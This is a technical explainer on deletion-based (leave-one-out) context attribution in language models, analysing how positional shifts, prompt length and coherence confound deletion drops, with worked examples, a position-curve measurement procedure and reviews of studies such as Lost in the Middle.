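# Positional, length and coherence confounds when deleting passages from a prompt

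## What a deletion test measures

The text given to a language model, called the prompt, often combines a question with material to read, such as web pages retrieved by a search assistant, contracts inserted by a legal tool, or files loaded by a coding agent. The model's answer draws partly on the prompt and partly on what the model learned in training. Context attribution research tries to establish which parts of the prompt caused the answer.

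The simplest method of context attribution is deletion, also called leave-one-out attribution. A researcher removes one part of the prompt, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta et al., 2026) lists three uses for it: crediting sources, finding text that a developer can cut, and detecting some poisoning attacks, in which an attacker plants text in a document to steer the answer. Deletion produces the same number for crediting a source and for deciding what to cut, although these two uses need different measurements.

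### The deletion drop

A prompt C consists of several passages and a question. A passage can be a document, a paragraph or a sentence, depending on the test. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding response tokens. This product becomes very small, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum, f(C), is the log-probability of the response given the prompt, measured in nats.

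The deletion drop of passage i is then

f(C) − f(C without passage i).

The tester scores the original response again under the shortened prompt. If its log-probability drops by d nats, the response has become e^d times less likely, so a drop of 0.69 nats means its probability has halved.

Suppose a prompt contains three sentences about a bridge. One gives its opening year as 1931, one names its engineer, and one describes a repainting. The question is when the bridge opened, and the model outputs "1931". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

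| Passage deleted | Probability of "1931" | Log-probability | Deletion drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | −0.105 | |
| Opening date | 0.06 | −2.813 | 2.708 |
| Engineer | 0.87 | −0.139 | 0.034 |
| Repainting | 0.92 | −0.083 | −0.022 |

Deleting the sentence with the opening date made the response 15 times less likely, and few people would dispute that the model relied on that sentence. The engineer sentence is harder to interpret because it contains no date, yet deleting it made the answer slightly less likely. Deleting the repainting sentence made the answer more likely. A small drop also doesn't show that a sentence is irrelevant. Deleting the sentence that states the date may cause hardly any drop if the model can produce the date from its training, or if the prompt gives the date twice, since either copy can stand in for the other.

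*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gave the field its name and many of its conventions. It studies contributive attribution, which means finding the text that caused a statement, as distinct from corroborative attribution, which means finding text that supports it. It defines a context ablation as a modification of the context that excludes certain sources (its word for passages, usually sentences), and implements this by removing their tokens and joining what remains. A footnote describes this as a design choice and mentions the alternative of replacing the excluded text with a placeholder.

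*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) defines leave-one-out attribution by the formula above and focuses on how much computation it takes. Scoring every passage requires one run of the model on the full prompt and one more for each passage, so a typical context from the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, with about 42 sentences, needs about 43 runs. ContextCite needs fewer. It deletes a random half of the context, typically 32 times, and fits a linear model that predicts the response's probability from which sentences were present. But each of those prompts has lost about half its text, so any effects of deletion beyond the removal of content are larger.

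The footnote's choice matters because researchers have not agreed on it. Liaw and colleagues define leave-one-out by deletion, but their algorithm needs to switch tokens off gradually, and they note "no consensus on the specific implementation" for doing so. They mask attention scores, which stops the model from using the chosen tokens but leaves them in the sequence. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also describe influence in terms of removal but ablate with an attention mask. Deletion moves the text after the passage to earlier positions, while masking leaves it in place. Two papers can therefore correctly report different drops for the same model, prompt and passage.

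The scores vary too. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies the method to records of an agent's actions and divides the drop by the number of response tokens. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) compares the model's whole next-token distributions with and without a sentence, instead of scoring one response. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check both how the researchers removed the passage and what they measured afterwards.

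### Removal effect and content effect

The removal effect is everything that changes when a passage is absent, including the positions of other passages and the length of the prompt. This is the right quantity for a developer deciding whether to cut a passage. Suppose an assistant retrieves ten documents per question, and its developer wants to know whether the seventh is worth its cost. Without it, users will get a shorter prompt with the old eighth document in seventh place, and a deletion test includes the effects of both changes. Filling the gap with a placeholder would estimate the behaviour of a prompt the developer doesn't plan to use.

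ContextCite's pruning experiment is good evidence that the side effects of deletion can be useful. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, where most of the supplied documents are distractors, and 1,000 from Natural Questions, where the context is a Wikipedia article. They scored each sentence in the context by its influence on the first answer, removed the low-scoring sentences, and asked the question again with the rest. The average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, rose on both datasets.

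This is a little surprising, because the procedure keeps only the text behind the original answer, which may have been wrong. Their explanation is that a long context can cause a model to fail in two ways. Either the model picks the wrong sentences, and pruning cannot help, or it picks the right ones and misreads them because irrelevant text distracts it. The gain must come from the second kind of failure, so part of the benefit came from removing text that interfered with how the model read the rest. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also found that pruning with their attention-based scores improved answers on 4,000 HotpotQA questions, and that the model answered much better from the two relevant documents alone than from the full set.

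Those experiments removed many passages at once and measured the quality of new answers, which is what a developer cares about. Deletion drops are a less direct guide to that quality, though they seem to add up fairly well. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the summed scores of its sentences. But that correlation is weak evidence about the case where two passages carry the same fact, each has a drop near zero, and a developer deletes both.

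The content effect is the part of the change that is due to what the passage says. Anyone asking whether the response rests on a particular source needs this part. A reader, for example, follows a citation to find evidence. If the cited passage scored highly only because deleting it pushed the passage with the real evidence into a worse position in the prompt, the reader finds text that has no bearing on the answer. An auditor checking whether a lending system relied on a sentence about the applicant's neighbourhood could be misled in the same way, with more at stake. Both use deletion only to measure a passage's influence and don't plan to remove anything from the actual prompt, so the side effects of deletion distort their measurement.

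The disruption effect is the part of the change that would also follow from deleting a comparable passage that the response does not depend on. It is a particular problem for systems that detect fabricated statements. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) removes each chunk of the context in turn and treats the largest per-token drop as a sign of how much a generated sentence depends on its most supportive chunk. Disruption would make an invented sentence look better grounded than it is, and taking the maximum makes this worse because the largest of many small disturbances tends to grow with the number of chunks.

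These confounds matter little when a passage dominates the response. ContextCite ranked an injected instruction as the most influential sentence in more than 95% of successful prompt-injection attacks, and a few hundredths of a nat of disruption would not have changed that ranking. The confounds matter more for moderate and small drops, where deletion tests have a poor record. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the effect of content without deleting anything. They found a value, often a date, that appeared both in the model's answer and in the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one in all the passages, and asked the question again. If the new answer contains the false value, it must have come from the passages, and if it repeats the original value, it came from memory.

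They then measured how well leave-one-out drops distinguished the two kinds of answer. Across six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.541 to 0.667. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen answer of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Disruption may not be the only cause of these low scores. The substitution changed the value in every passage, whereas leave-one-out removes a single passage and can leave a second copy of the date in place. The labels are also imperfect. On a sample from the largest model, the majority vote of three human annotators matched them in 82.8% of cases. Even with those allowances, a deletion drop on its own is weak evidence that an answer came from the passages.

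The removal effect can be written as the content effect plus the disruption effect, and most controls rely on something like this sum to subtract out the disruption. But the two effects can interact. For instance, a passage may matter more when the prompt is long, and then the split between content and disruption depends on which comparison the researcher makes.

### Why a positive drop proves little

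When a response is sampled from the model on the intact prompt, any change to the prompt that alters the output distribution should produce a positive drop on average, so a deletion drop above zero is not by itself a finding.

Let P(r) be the probability of response r under the intact prompt and Q(r) its probability under the changed one. The drop for that response is log P(r) − log Q(r). Responses turn up with probability P(r), so the expected drop is

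Σ P(r) log [P(r) / Q(r)],

which is the definition of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. It cannot be negative. Since log x is never greater than x − 1, the sum of P(r) log [Q(r) / P(r)] is at most the sum of Q(r) − P(r), which is at most zero, and the expected drop is minus that quantity. It equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. The argument makes no reference to what the change was. It holds for deleting the crucial passage, deleting a useless one, swapping two passages, or adding a blank line.

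For example, a model might give answer A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2 under the intact prompt, and 0.7 and 0.3 after a trivial edit. If the model sampled A, the drop in log-probability is log(0.8/0.7), or 0.134 nats. If it sampled B, the drop is log(0.2/0.3), or −0.405 nats. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, the average drop is only about 0.026 nats, because the negative drop nearly cancels the positive one.

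That near-cancellation depends on keeping the negative scores. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative leave-one-out scores to zero before converting the rest into shares, which in the two-answer case would roughly quadruple the average, from 0.026 to 0.107 nats. The method then labels a passage as in-context support if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. Because the shares add up to one, at least one passage must reach that threshold whenever any drop is positive, even if every drop is due to disruption.

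The expected drop in log-probability grows with the length of the response, because the KL divergence over a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each of its tokens. A change that shifts each next-token distribution by 0.005 nats on average yields an expected drop of 1 nat over 200 tokens. ContextCite counted a sentence as relevant when deleting it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more, which is a change of at least 0.69 nats in log-probability. It applied that criterion to single sentences of the response, over which much less divergence can accumulate. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the dependence on response length but leaves the average drop positive.

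The drop measures how far the model has moved from its old behaviour, so it can be positive even when the deleted passage was hurting. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.6, and deleting a misleading passage raises it to 0.9. The expected drop over sampled responses is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 nats. This is twelve times the drop from the trivial edit above, even though the deletion improves accuracy. A developer should therefore also check the accuracy of fresh answers.

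Greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable next token, breaks the identity. The same prompt always yields the same response, so rarer answers never appear and can't pull the average down. If the deletion lowers A's probability from 0.8 to 0.7, every run shows a drop of 0.134 nats. If it raises A's probability to 0.9, every run shows a drop of −0.118, although the average over sampled responses would still be positive. Greedy drops can therefore be negative on average, but a positive average is more likely. For example, if an irrelevant edit is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of A by 1, A's probability goes from 0.80 to about 0.92 or about 0.60, and the two drops, −0.135 and 0.295, average to 0.08. The average is positive because a high probability has more room to fall than to rise. Sampling at one temperature and scoring at another, or keeping only the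 correct responses, also breaks the identity.

Some researchers check whether the answer changes instead of using log-probabilities. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) aim to measure a document's influence by KL divergence, but their software did not expose token probabilities, so they regenerate the answer without the document and compare the wording and citations. They prove that when the model is nearly certain of each token, a changed answer implies a sizeable divergence at the first token where the two answers differ. An unchanged greedy answer does not show that the passage had no influence, because probabilities can shift a good deal before the top choice changes. A changed answer does show that the removal had an effect, though that effect may still be disruption to the prompt.

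A deletion test should measure how far a drop exceeds what a harmless change would produce. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes this comparison for prompt edits in general, using paraphrases and an added irrelevant sentence as the harmless changes. For deletion, the natural counterpart is a sham deletion, which removes a comparable passage that the researcher expects to be irrelevant.

### What deletion changes besides content

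Removing a passage alters at least four other things about the prompt:

- Positions: every passage after the gap moves up one slot, while those before it stay where they were.
- Length: the model has fewer tokens to read, and the remaining passages make up a larger share of them.
- Competition: a passage that resembled or contradicted the useful one no longer draws the model away from it.
- Labels and discourse: numbering may skip, a pronoun may lose the name it referred to, and the text may no longer connect at the seam, the point where the two sides of the gap now meet.

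## How deletion moves the remaining passages

Of the three confounds, the change of position is the easiest to work out on paper. Suppose a prompt has a short instruction, then ten passages of 200 tokens each, then the question. A tester deletes the fourth passage and closes the gap. Passages 1 to 3 keep their slots but are now 200 tokens closer to the question. Passages 5 to 10 stay the same distance from the question but are now 200 tokens closer to the start and one slot earlier. The table counts tokens from the start of the first passage.

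| Passage | Slot | First token | Tokens between passage and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1,800 → 1,600 |
| 3 | 3 → 3 | 401 → 401 | 1,400 → 1,200 |
| 5 | 5 → 4 | 801 → 601 | 1,000 → 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 → 9 | 1,801 → 1,601 | 0 → 0 |

Distances across the gap also shrink. Passages 3 and 5 had 200 tokens between them and are now adjacent. If the prompt puts the question before the passages, passages 5 to 10 move closer to it instead.

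The deletion also affects the two groups differently inside the model. Most current language models are decoder-only, so each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Such a model therefore processes passages 1 to 3 identically whether or not passage 4 follows. Their influence changes only when the question and the response draw on them, now from a shorter distance. Passages 5 to 10 are as far from the question as before, but the model now processes them without passage 4 in front of them.

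### Why distance matters to the model

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which combine information from different tokens through attention. For each token, the model computes a query vector and a key vector. The attention score of token m on an earlier token n is the dot product of m's query and n's key, and a higher score gives n more weight in what the model computes at m. A plain dot product does not depend on the tokens' positions, so designers have to build position information into the model.

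The usual way is rotary position embedding, which Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe as a core component of modern Transformers. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow through an angle proportional to the token's index. The query's arrow turns by mθ and the key's by nθ. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them, so each pair contributes

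|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

to the score, where φ is the angle between the arrows before rotation. The indices enter only through the difference m − n. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) and *Translution* (2025) both describe the method in these terms: attention scores depend on relative distance alone.

Moving two tokens by the same amount therefore does not change the rotary part of their score. In the example, the question and passages 5 to 10 all move 200 tokens towards the start, so the distances between them stay the same. The question and passage 3 come 200 tokens closer to each other, and the angle in the formula changes by 200θ. Each pair of numbers has its own θ. In the original design, the fastest pair turns one radian per token and the slowest about a ten-thousandth of that, so a 200-token change turns the fastest by almost 32 full circles and the slowest by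 about one degree. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) plots how different attention dimensions respond to distance on different scales.

The formula shows how distance can enter the score, but a tester has to measure which distances a model favours, because that depends on what the model learned in training.

### Deleting one passage or half of them

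Deleting one passage moves each remaining passage one passage-length closer to either the start of the prompt or the question. ContextCite's random deletions move them much further. If each passage has an even chance of deletion, a surviving passage in slot k has on average (k − 1)/2 passages before it, because half of the original k − 1 survive. In a prompt of ten 200-token passages, a passage in slot 10 lands on average in slot 5.5, 900 tokens closer to the start, and its new slot varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1.5. A passage in slot 1 stays first but moves an average of 900 tokens closer to the question. A passage in slot 6 moves on average 500 tokens closer to the start and 400 closer to the question.

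Random halving also changes which passages come first and last more often than deleting one passage at a time does. When a tester deletes one of ten passages at a time, passage 9 becomes the last passage once and passage 8 never does. Under random halving, passage 9 is last in half of the prompts that contain it, and passage 8 in a quarter.

These larger movements do not make ContextCite's scores worse in proportion. Its linear model estimates a passage's weight by comparing prompts that contain the passage with prompts that lack it, across varied arrangements of the other passages. Adding one passage pushes the later ones back by only one slot, and averaging over arrangements reduces the effect of any particular slot. But ContextCite usually uses 32 prompts, which is few for averaging, so the movements add noise to every weight. The evidence also often sits in a slot it didn't occupy when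 the model wrote the response.

### How a shift becomes a false score

A position curve plots performance, here the log-probability of the response, against the slot of the useful passage. Suppose this log-probability is 0.6 nats higher when the useful passage is in the last of ten slots than when it is in the slot before. The evidence for the response is in passage 9, and passage 10 is about something else. With the full prompt, the response has a probability of 0.45. Deleting passage 10 makes passage 9 the last passage and raises the probability to 0.82. The deletion drop of passage 10 is −0.6 nats, which looks like strong evidence that the passage was harmful even though its text had no bearing on the answer. Any other irrelevant text of that length in slot 10 would have received the same score.

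The effect can also have the opposite sign. The response had probability 0.45, and deleting passage 10 lowers the combined probability of the other possible responses from 0.55 to 0.18. If the model had given one of those instead, its log-probability would drop by at least about 1.1 nats on average, and passage 10 would look like the source of a response it had nothing to do with. Averaged over sampled responses, the drop is at least 0.34 nats.

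Deletion can also move misleading passages closer to the question. Suppose passage 3 gives the right date, passage 9 gives a plausible wrong one, and passage 10 is again irrelevant. Deleting passage 10 puts the wrong date next to the question. If the probability of the right date then falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the deletion score credits passage 10 with 0.29 nats of support.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, provide evidence that the effect of a misleading passage also depends on its position. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system supplies the passages. They told the model Qwen 2.5 7B to abstain if the passages did not contain the answer, then moved one highly distracting passage through ten slots, with only weakly distracting passages around it. The probability that the model answered anyway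 was 36–44% when the highly distracting passage was at the beginning or end and 28–34% when it was in the middle.

One of their examples is close to the case above. The question is when the United States last hosted the Olympics, and the reference answer is 2002. With the relevant passage in slot 2 and a distractor about the Summer Games in slot 5, the model answered 1996. When they moved only the distractor, to slot 3, it answered 2002. A deletion that moved the distractor by the same amount would have changed the answer without removing any information relevant to the question.

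### How large position effects are

The best-known measurements come from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They paired each of 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google with one Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. They added 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant. Each passage had at most 100 tokens. They then moved the answer passage to different positions in the list and checked whether the model's output contained a correct answer.

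Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the answer passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20%. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages. It scored 88.3% when given only the answer passage. MPT-30B-Instruct, which doesn't use rotary encoding, also showed a U-shaped curve, so the shape isn't specific to rotary encoding.

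Even among the 2023 models, the shape varied. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters favoured only late passages, while the 13- and 70-billion versions showed the U. *“Lost in the Middle” Replicates*, a LessWrong post, reports a small replication with a compressed version of the 7-billion model and ten passages. It found a dip at the fourth slot but describes the curve as more like a "Nike Swoosh" than a U. Results were more mixed with longer prompts and newer models. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with the target fact at six depths and found that models generally favoured text nearest the end. For long inputs, they often did better with the fact in the middle than at the start. In *Summary of a Haystack* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did better with the relevant documents at the bottom of the prompt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with them at the top.

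A tester therefore cannot rely on a position curve measured on another model, and one measured on the same model with different passages may not be safe either. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) placed the answer passage in every position in lists of five and ten. With five passages, and distractors that were related to the question but lacked the answer, Llama-2 7B did 12.45% worse when the answer passage was last than when it was first, while Mixtral did 6.81% better. With randomly chosen distractors the differences were 1.16% and 1.95%. On another dataset Llama-2 did best with the answer in the middle, the reverse of the U-shaped curve. The position effect seems to arise largely when the model has to choose between similar passages, as it usually does in a retrieval system.

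Some studies find that position has very little effect. Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a model five passages per question and moved the relevant ones as a block. The share of exactly correct answers was 0.5447 with the block at the beginning, 0.5391 in the middle and 0.5567 at the end. The design probably contributed to these small differences. Each question had two, three or four relevant passages, and a block of four in a list of five can only move by one slot. Their system also generated its answers with Flan-T5-XL, an encoder–decoder model, which can use later passages when processing earlier ones. Liu, Lin and colleagues had found models of this type fairly insensitive to position on inputs no longer than those they were trained on.

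Cuconasu and colleagues measured how Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy changed with the position of one relevant passage among four weak distractors, using 500 questions from each of three datasets. From the first slot to the last, accuracy was 80.80, 79.00, 79.20, 79.93 and 82.73%. Across their controlled tests, accuracy varied by up to 5 percentage points with position. The effect largely disappeared when they used the top five passages from a real search system. They found no significant difference, for any of the four models they tested, between a random order and the search system's own order, its reverse, or two orders designed around the model's position curves.

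That result is reassuring for a developer deciding how to order passages, but it doesn't make deletion tests safe. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute it to search systems' tendency to rank both relevant and highly distracting passages near the top. An order that moves the relevant passages into favoured positions therefore moves the distracting ones there too, and over many questions the gains and losses offset each other. A deletion test usually concerns one prompt and one response, where either the gain or the loss may dominate. The Olympic example and the null result, both reported in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, are therefore compatible.

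The effect of a deletion also depends on whether the model responds to distance in tokens or to a passage's place in the list. *Attention Basin* (Yi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured attention from the question's tokens to each document in ten models. The first and last documents received the most. When the researchers removed punctuation, capital letters and the numbered document labels, so that the documents ran together, the pattern vanished. They conclude that the models detect a set of documents and attend most to its first and last members. If so, deleting passage 4 of ten does little harm, since the first and last passages stay the same. Deleting passage 1 or passage 10 puts a neighbour in first or last place, so the results of those deletions are the least trustworthy. Deleting one sentence from a long document would not change the order of the documents.

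The evidence for this reading is incomplete, because stripping punctuation and capitals also makes text harder to read, and attention is an imperfect measure of influence on the answer. The researchers did find that, with two relevant documents and one irrelevant one, accuracy was higher in the orders where the relevant documents drew the most attention. They also built a method that puts the most relevant document in the position that receives the most attention. In one comparison, it raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 39.47% with a random order to 42.17%, but that of InternLM3-8B-Instruct only from 41.41% to 41.56%.

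Position effects are much larger when the useful passage is short and the prompt is long. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on evidence of three sizes, embedded in about 20,000 tokens of distractors. On biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94% correctly when a minimal statement of the answer was at the start and 33% when it was near the end. When the answer was wrapped in a database query and its results, accuracy fell only from 84% to 65%. The minimal statement was sufficient on its own, since the model scored 96% when it saw nothing else. The position effect was smaller on general-knowledge questions. The study kept the distractors fixed, so larger evidence also made up more of the prompt, and the results cannot separate the effect of its size from that of its share.

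Deletion tests often score single sentences in long prompts, where this experiment found the steepest curves. But deleting one sentence moves its neighbours by only a few dozen tokens, so a steep curve over the whole prompt may still mean a small change per deletion. Deleting whole documents to find a short piece of evidence is riskier, since the evidence may move by thousands of tokens.

*Rank4Gen* (2026) tried every order of the relevant passages alone and found substantial differences in answer quality, with the best order differing between models. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), a reproducibility study, found that the choice of questions is a major source of variance, and that small question sets can mask or exaggerate ordering effects. For example, if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, its measured accuracy over 50 questions has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points,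 which is larger than the whole spread of the five-slot curve above. Over 500 questions, the standard error is still 1.8 points. Using the same questions in every slot makes the comparison between slots less noisy, because a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds no noise.

Results by passage position are hard to find for the frontier models of 2026, and the nearest evidence is indirect. *VELD-QA* (2026) compares answers based only on the right pages of a long document with answers based on the top three pages from a search. When those three included all the right pages, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower with the search results, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro scored 25.9 and 19.9 points lower. These losses reflect the extra pages as well as position. An average loss of a few points makes a large position effect unlikely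 across three pages, but this can't be extended to prompts with a hundred passages. The current version of *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) has models judge which of two summaries is better. GPT-4o often strongly favoured whichever came first, while GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to the order but still affected by it. Newer models are probably less sensitive to position on short prompts, but the evidence is too thin to assume there is no effect.

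### Measuring a position curve and bounding the error

A tester who can run the model can measure its position curve once and reuse it in many deletion tests. The procedure adapts the design of Liu, Lin and colleagues.

1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly with only the useful passage in the prompt and incorrectly with no passages. Otherwise the curve mixes position effects with memory or with plain difficulty.
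2. Build prompts like those in the deletion test, with the same number of passages, the same labels and the question in the same place. Make the useful passage as long as the passages under test, and fill the other slots with passages that are only weakly related to the question. Leave the useful passage's wording alone, since the answer's place inside a passage may matter too (*RAG-Stress* (2026) varies it with the document order fixed).
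3. Choose a response to score for each question.
4. Move the useful passage through every slot, keep the others in the same relative order, and record the log-probability of the response each time.
5. Average over questions to get the curve, and keep the separate results for each question.

If the tester samples the response with the useful passage in slot 1, the KL argument applies again. The average log-probability of such responses is at least as high with the passage in slot 1 as in any other slot, so the curve will show a preference for slot 1 even if the model has none. Scoring the reference answer avoids this. Sampling one response with the passage in each slot and scoring every response in every slot also treats the slots equally.

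The prompt length in step 2 matters because a curve can change shape as passages are added. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) had models rate the relevance of passages in batches, using 15 random orders to separate the effect of a passage's position from that of its content. With 30 passages in a batch, the ratings distinguished relevant from irrelevant passages about equally well throughout, but with 90 they barely did so near the end. When there are dozens of slots, using random orders also takes fewer model calls than testing each passage in every slot.

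To choose the number of questions, the tester can follow the idea behind *Lost in the Evidence?* and draw repeated random subsets of, for example, 50, 100 and 200 questions. If the curves from subsets of the same size have different best slots, that size is too small. Yi and colleagues needed about 400 samples for a stable profile of attention by slot. With ten slots, 400 questions take 4,000 runs of the model, none of which has to generate text.

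Suppose the curve for ten passages comes out as follows, in nats. The numbers are invented.

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | −0.50 | −0.70 | −0.85 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.90 | −0.85 | −0.80 | −0.20 |

Deleting passage 4 of ten moves the passage in slot 7 to slot 6 of nine. Counted in passages, it is now as far from the start as slot 6 was and as far from the question as slot 7 was. Its position effect should therefore change by between zero and 0.05 nats, the full difference between slots 6 and 7. Similarly, deleting a later passage should move the position effect of a passage in slot k by at most one step, towards the value of slot k + 1. This assumes that the curve for nine passages has much the same shape as the curve for ten, which the tester can check by measuring both.

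If L(k) is the curve's value at slot k, the positional error in a single deletion, for a response that rests on one passage, is at most about

max over k of |L(k + 1) − L(k)|.

In the example, the bound is 0.6 nats, the step from slot 9 to slot 10. It is loose for most deletions because only that pair of slots has such a large step. If the tester knows where the evidence is, the local step is a better guide. If the response relies on passage 7, a drop of 0.3 nats from deleting passage 4 is six times the local step, so position is unlikely to explain it, although the shorter prompt or the loss of a competing passage still might. If the evidence is in passage 9, a score of 0.3 or −0.3 for passage 10 is within the error, so the tester learns nothing about what passage 10 contributes.

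Random halving can move a passage across most of the list, so the step between neighbouring positions is too small a bound for any single prompt it produces. The appropriate bound is the range of the whole curve (its maximum minus its minimum), which Bianchi and colleagues use to summarise sensitivity to position. Here the range is 0.75 nats. For the accuracy curve of Qwen 2.5 7B, the largest step between neighbours is 2.8 points and the range is 3.7 points.

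The average curve can hide large effects in individual prompts. If moving the evidence up one slot raises the log-probability by 1 nat for half of the questions and lowers it by 1 nat for the other half, the average step is zero and the bound is useless for any single response. To judge one response, a tester should therefore keep the results for each question, take the absolute value of each step, and use a high percentile of those values, such as the 95th, instead of the average. The average curve is enough for a test that reports only the mean drop over hundreds of responses.

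The allowance needs to be larger when the response draws on several passages, because each of them may move and the steps add up in the worst case. The same is true when the prompt contains a passage with a convincing wrong answer, because that passage moves too, and a curve measured among weak distractors will miss its effect. The tester can measure this effect by repeating the procedure with the useful passage fixed and the misleading one moved from slot to slot. Cuconasu and colleagues found that accuracy was 2.3 points lower with a strong distractor in slot 5 than in slot 3 when the relevant passage was in slot 1 or 2, but 0.8 points higher when the relevant passage was in slot 4.

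The bound is an allowance for error and should not be subtracted from a drop as a correction, because we don't know whether the shift made the drop larger or smaller in a particular prompt. To estimate the drop without the position effect, a tester has to reorder the passages in that prompt and average the results.

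## How a shorter context changes the answer

Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt. If extra text makes a model worse at using evidence, then deleting any passage, even an irrelevant one, should help a response that rests on the remaining evidence. The deletion score would then include a gain unrelated to what the passage says. Researchers have mostly measured this effect in reverse, by taking a problem the model can solve from a short prompt, adding irrelevant text, and recording how much worse the model does.

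### Adding text that carries no information

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split each problem into evidence, which holds everything needed to solve it, and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. They used four tasks:

- Variable summation: the evidence gives the values of 50 integer variables, and the question asks for the sum of three of them.
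- GSM8K, a set of maths word problems: the evidence is the problem with worked steps, and the question asks for a particular quantity.
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions: the evidence is the exam question, and the four options come after the filler.
- HumanEval, a programming test: the evidence is a function's definition and description, and the instruction to write it comes after the filler.

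The main models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which accept up to 128,000 and 32,000 tokens respectively. In a separate run, the researchers asked the models to copy the evidence word for word, to check that they could still find it. Llama copied 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, both with no filler and with 30,000 tokens of it. Mistral fell short of the "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title, as its score for copying MMLU problems dropped by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens. Up to 15,000 tokens, however, no copying score fell by more than 8.2 points, while accuracy on the tasks had already fallen much further.

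The researchers tried four kinds of filler. The first was essays by the programmer Paul Graham. The second was whitespace, which they chose as the least distracting text available. The third was masked filler, which the model could not see but which still counted in the position numbers. The fourth was whitespace placed before the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each.

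| Model and task | Accuracy with no filler (%) | Essays | Whitespace | Masked filler | Whitespace before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable summation | 96.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, variable summation | 68.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
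| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| Average | 66.5 | 40.6 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 13.7 |

Essay filler caused a larger loss than whitespace in every row, so the content of the filler matters even when it is irrelevant to the question. Keeping the evidence next to the question roughly halved the average loss from whitespace, which suggests that much of that loss was a position effect.

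The remaining 14-point loss is harder to explain. Moving the whitespace in front of the evidence doesn't change the distance between question and evidence, so the rotary part of the attention score between them also stays the same. The loss could come from the model attending to the whitespace, from the evidence being farther from the start of the prompt, or from a change in how the model processes the evidence after 30,000 blank tokens. None of the four conditions changes only the number of tokens.

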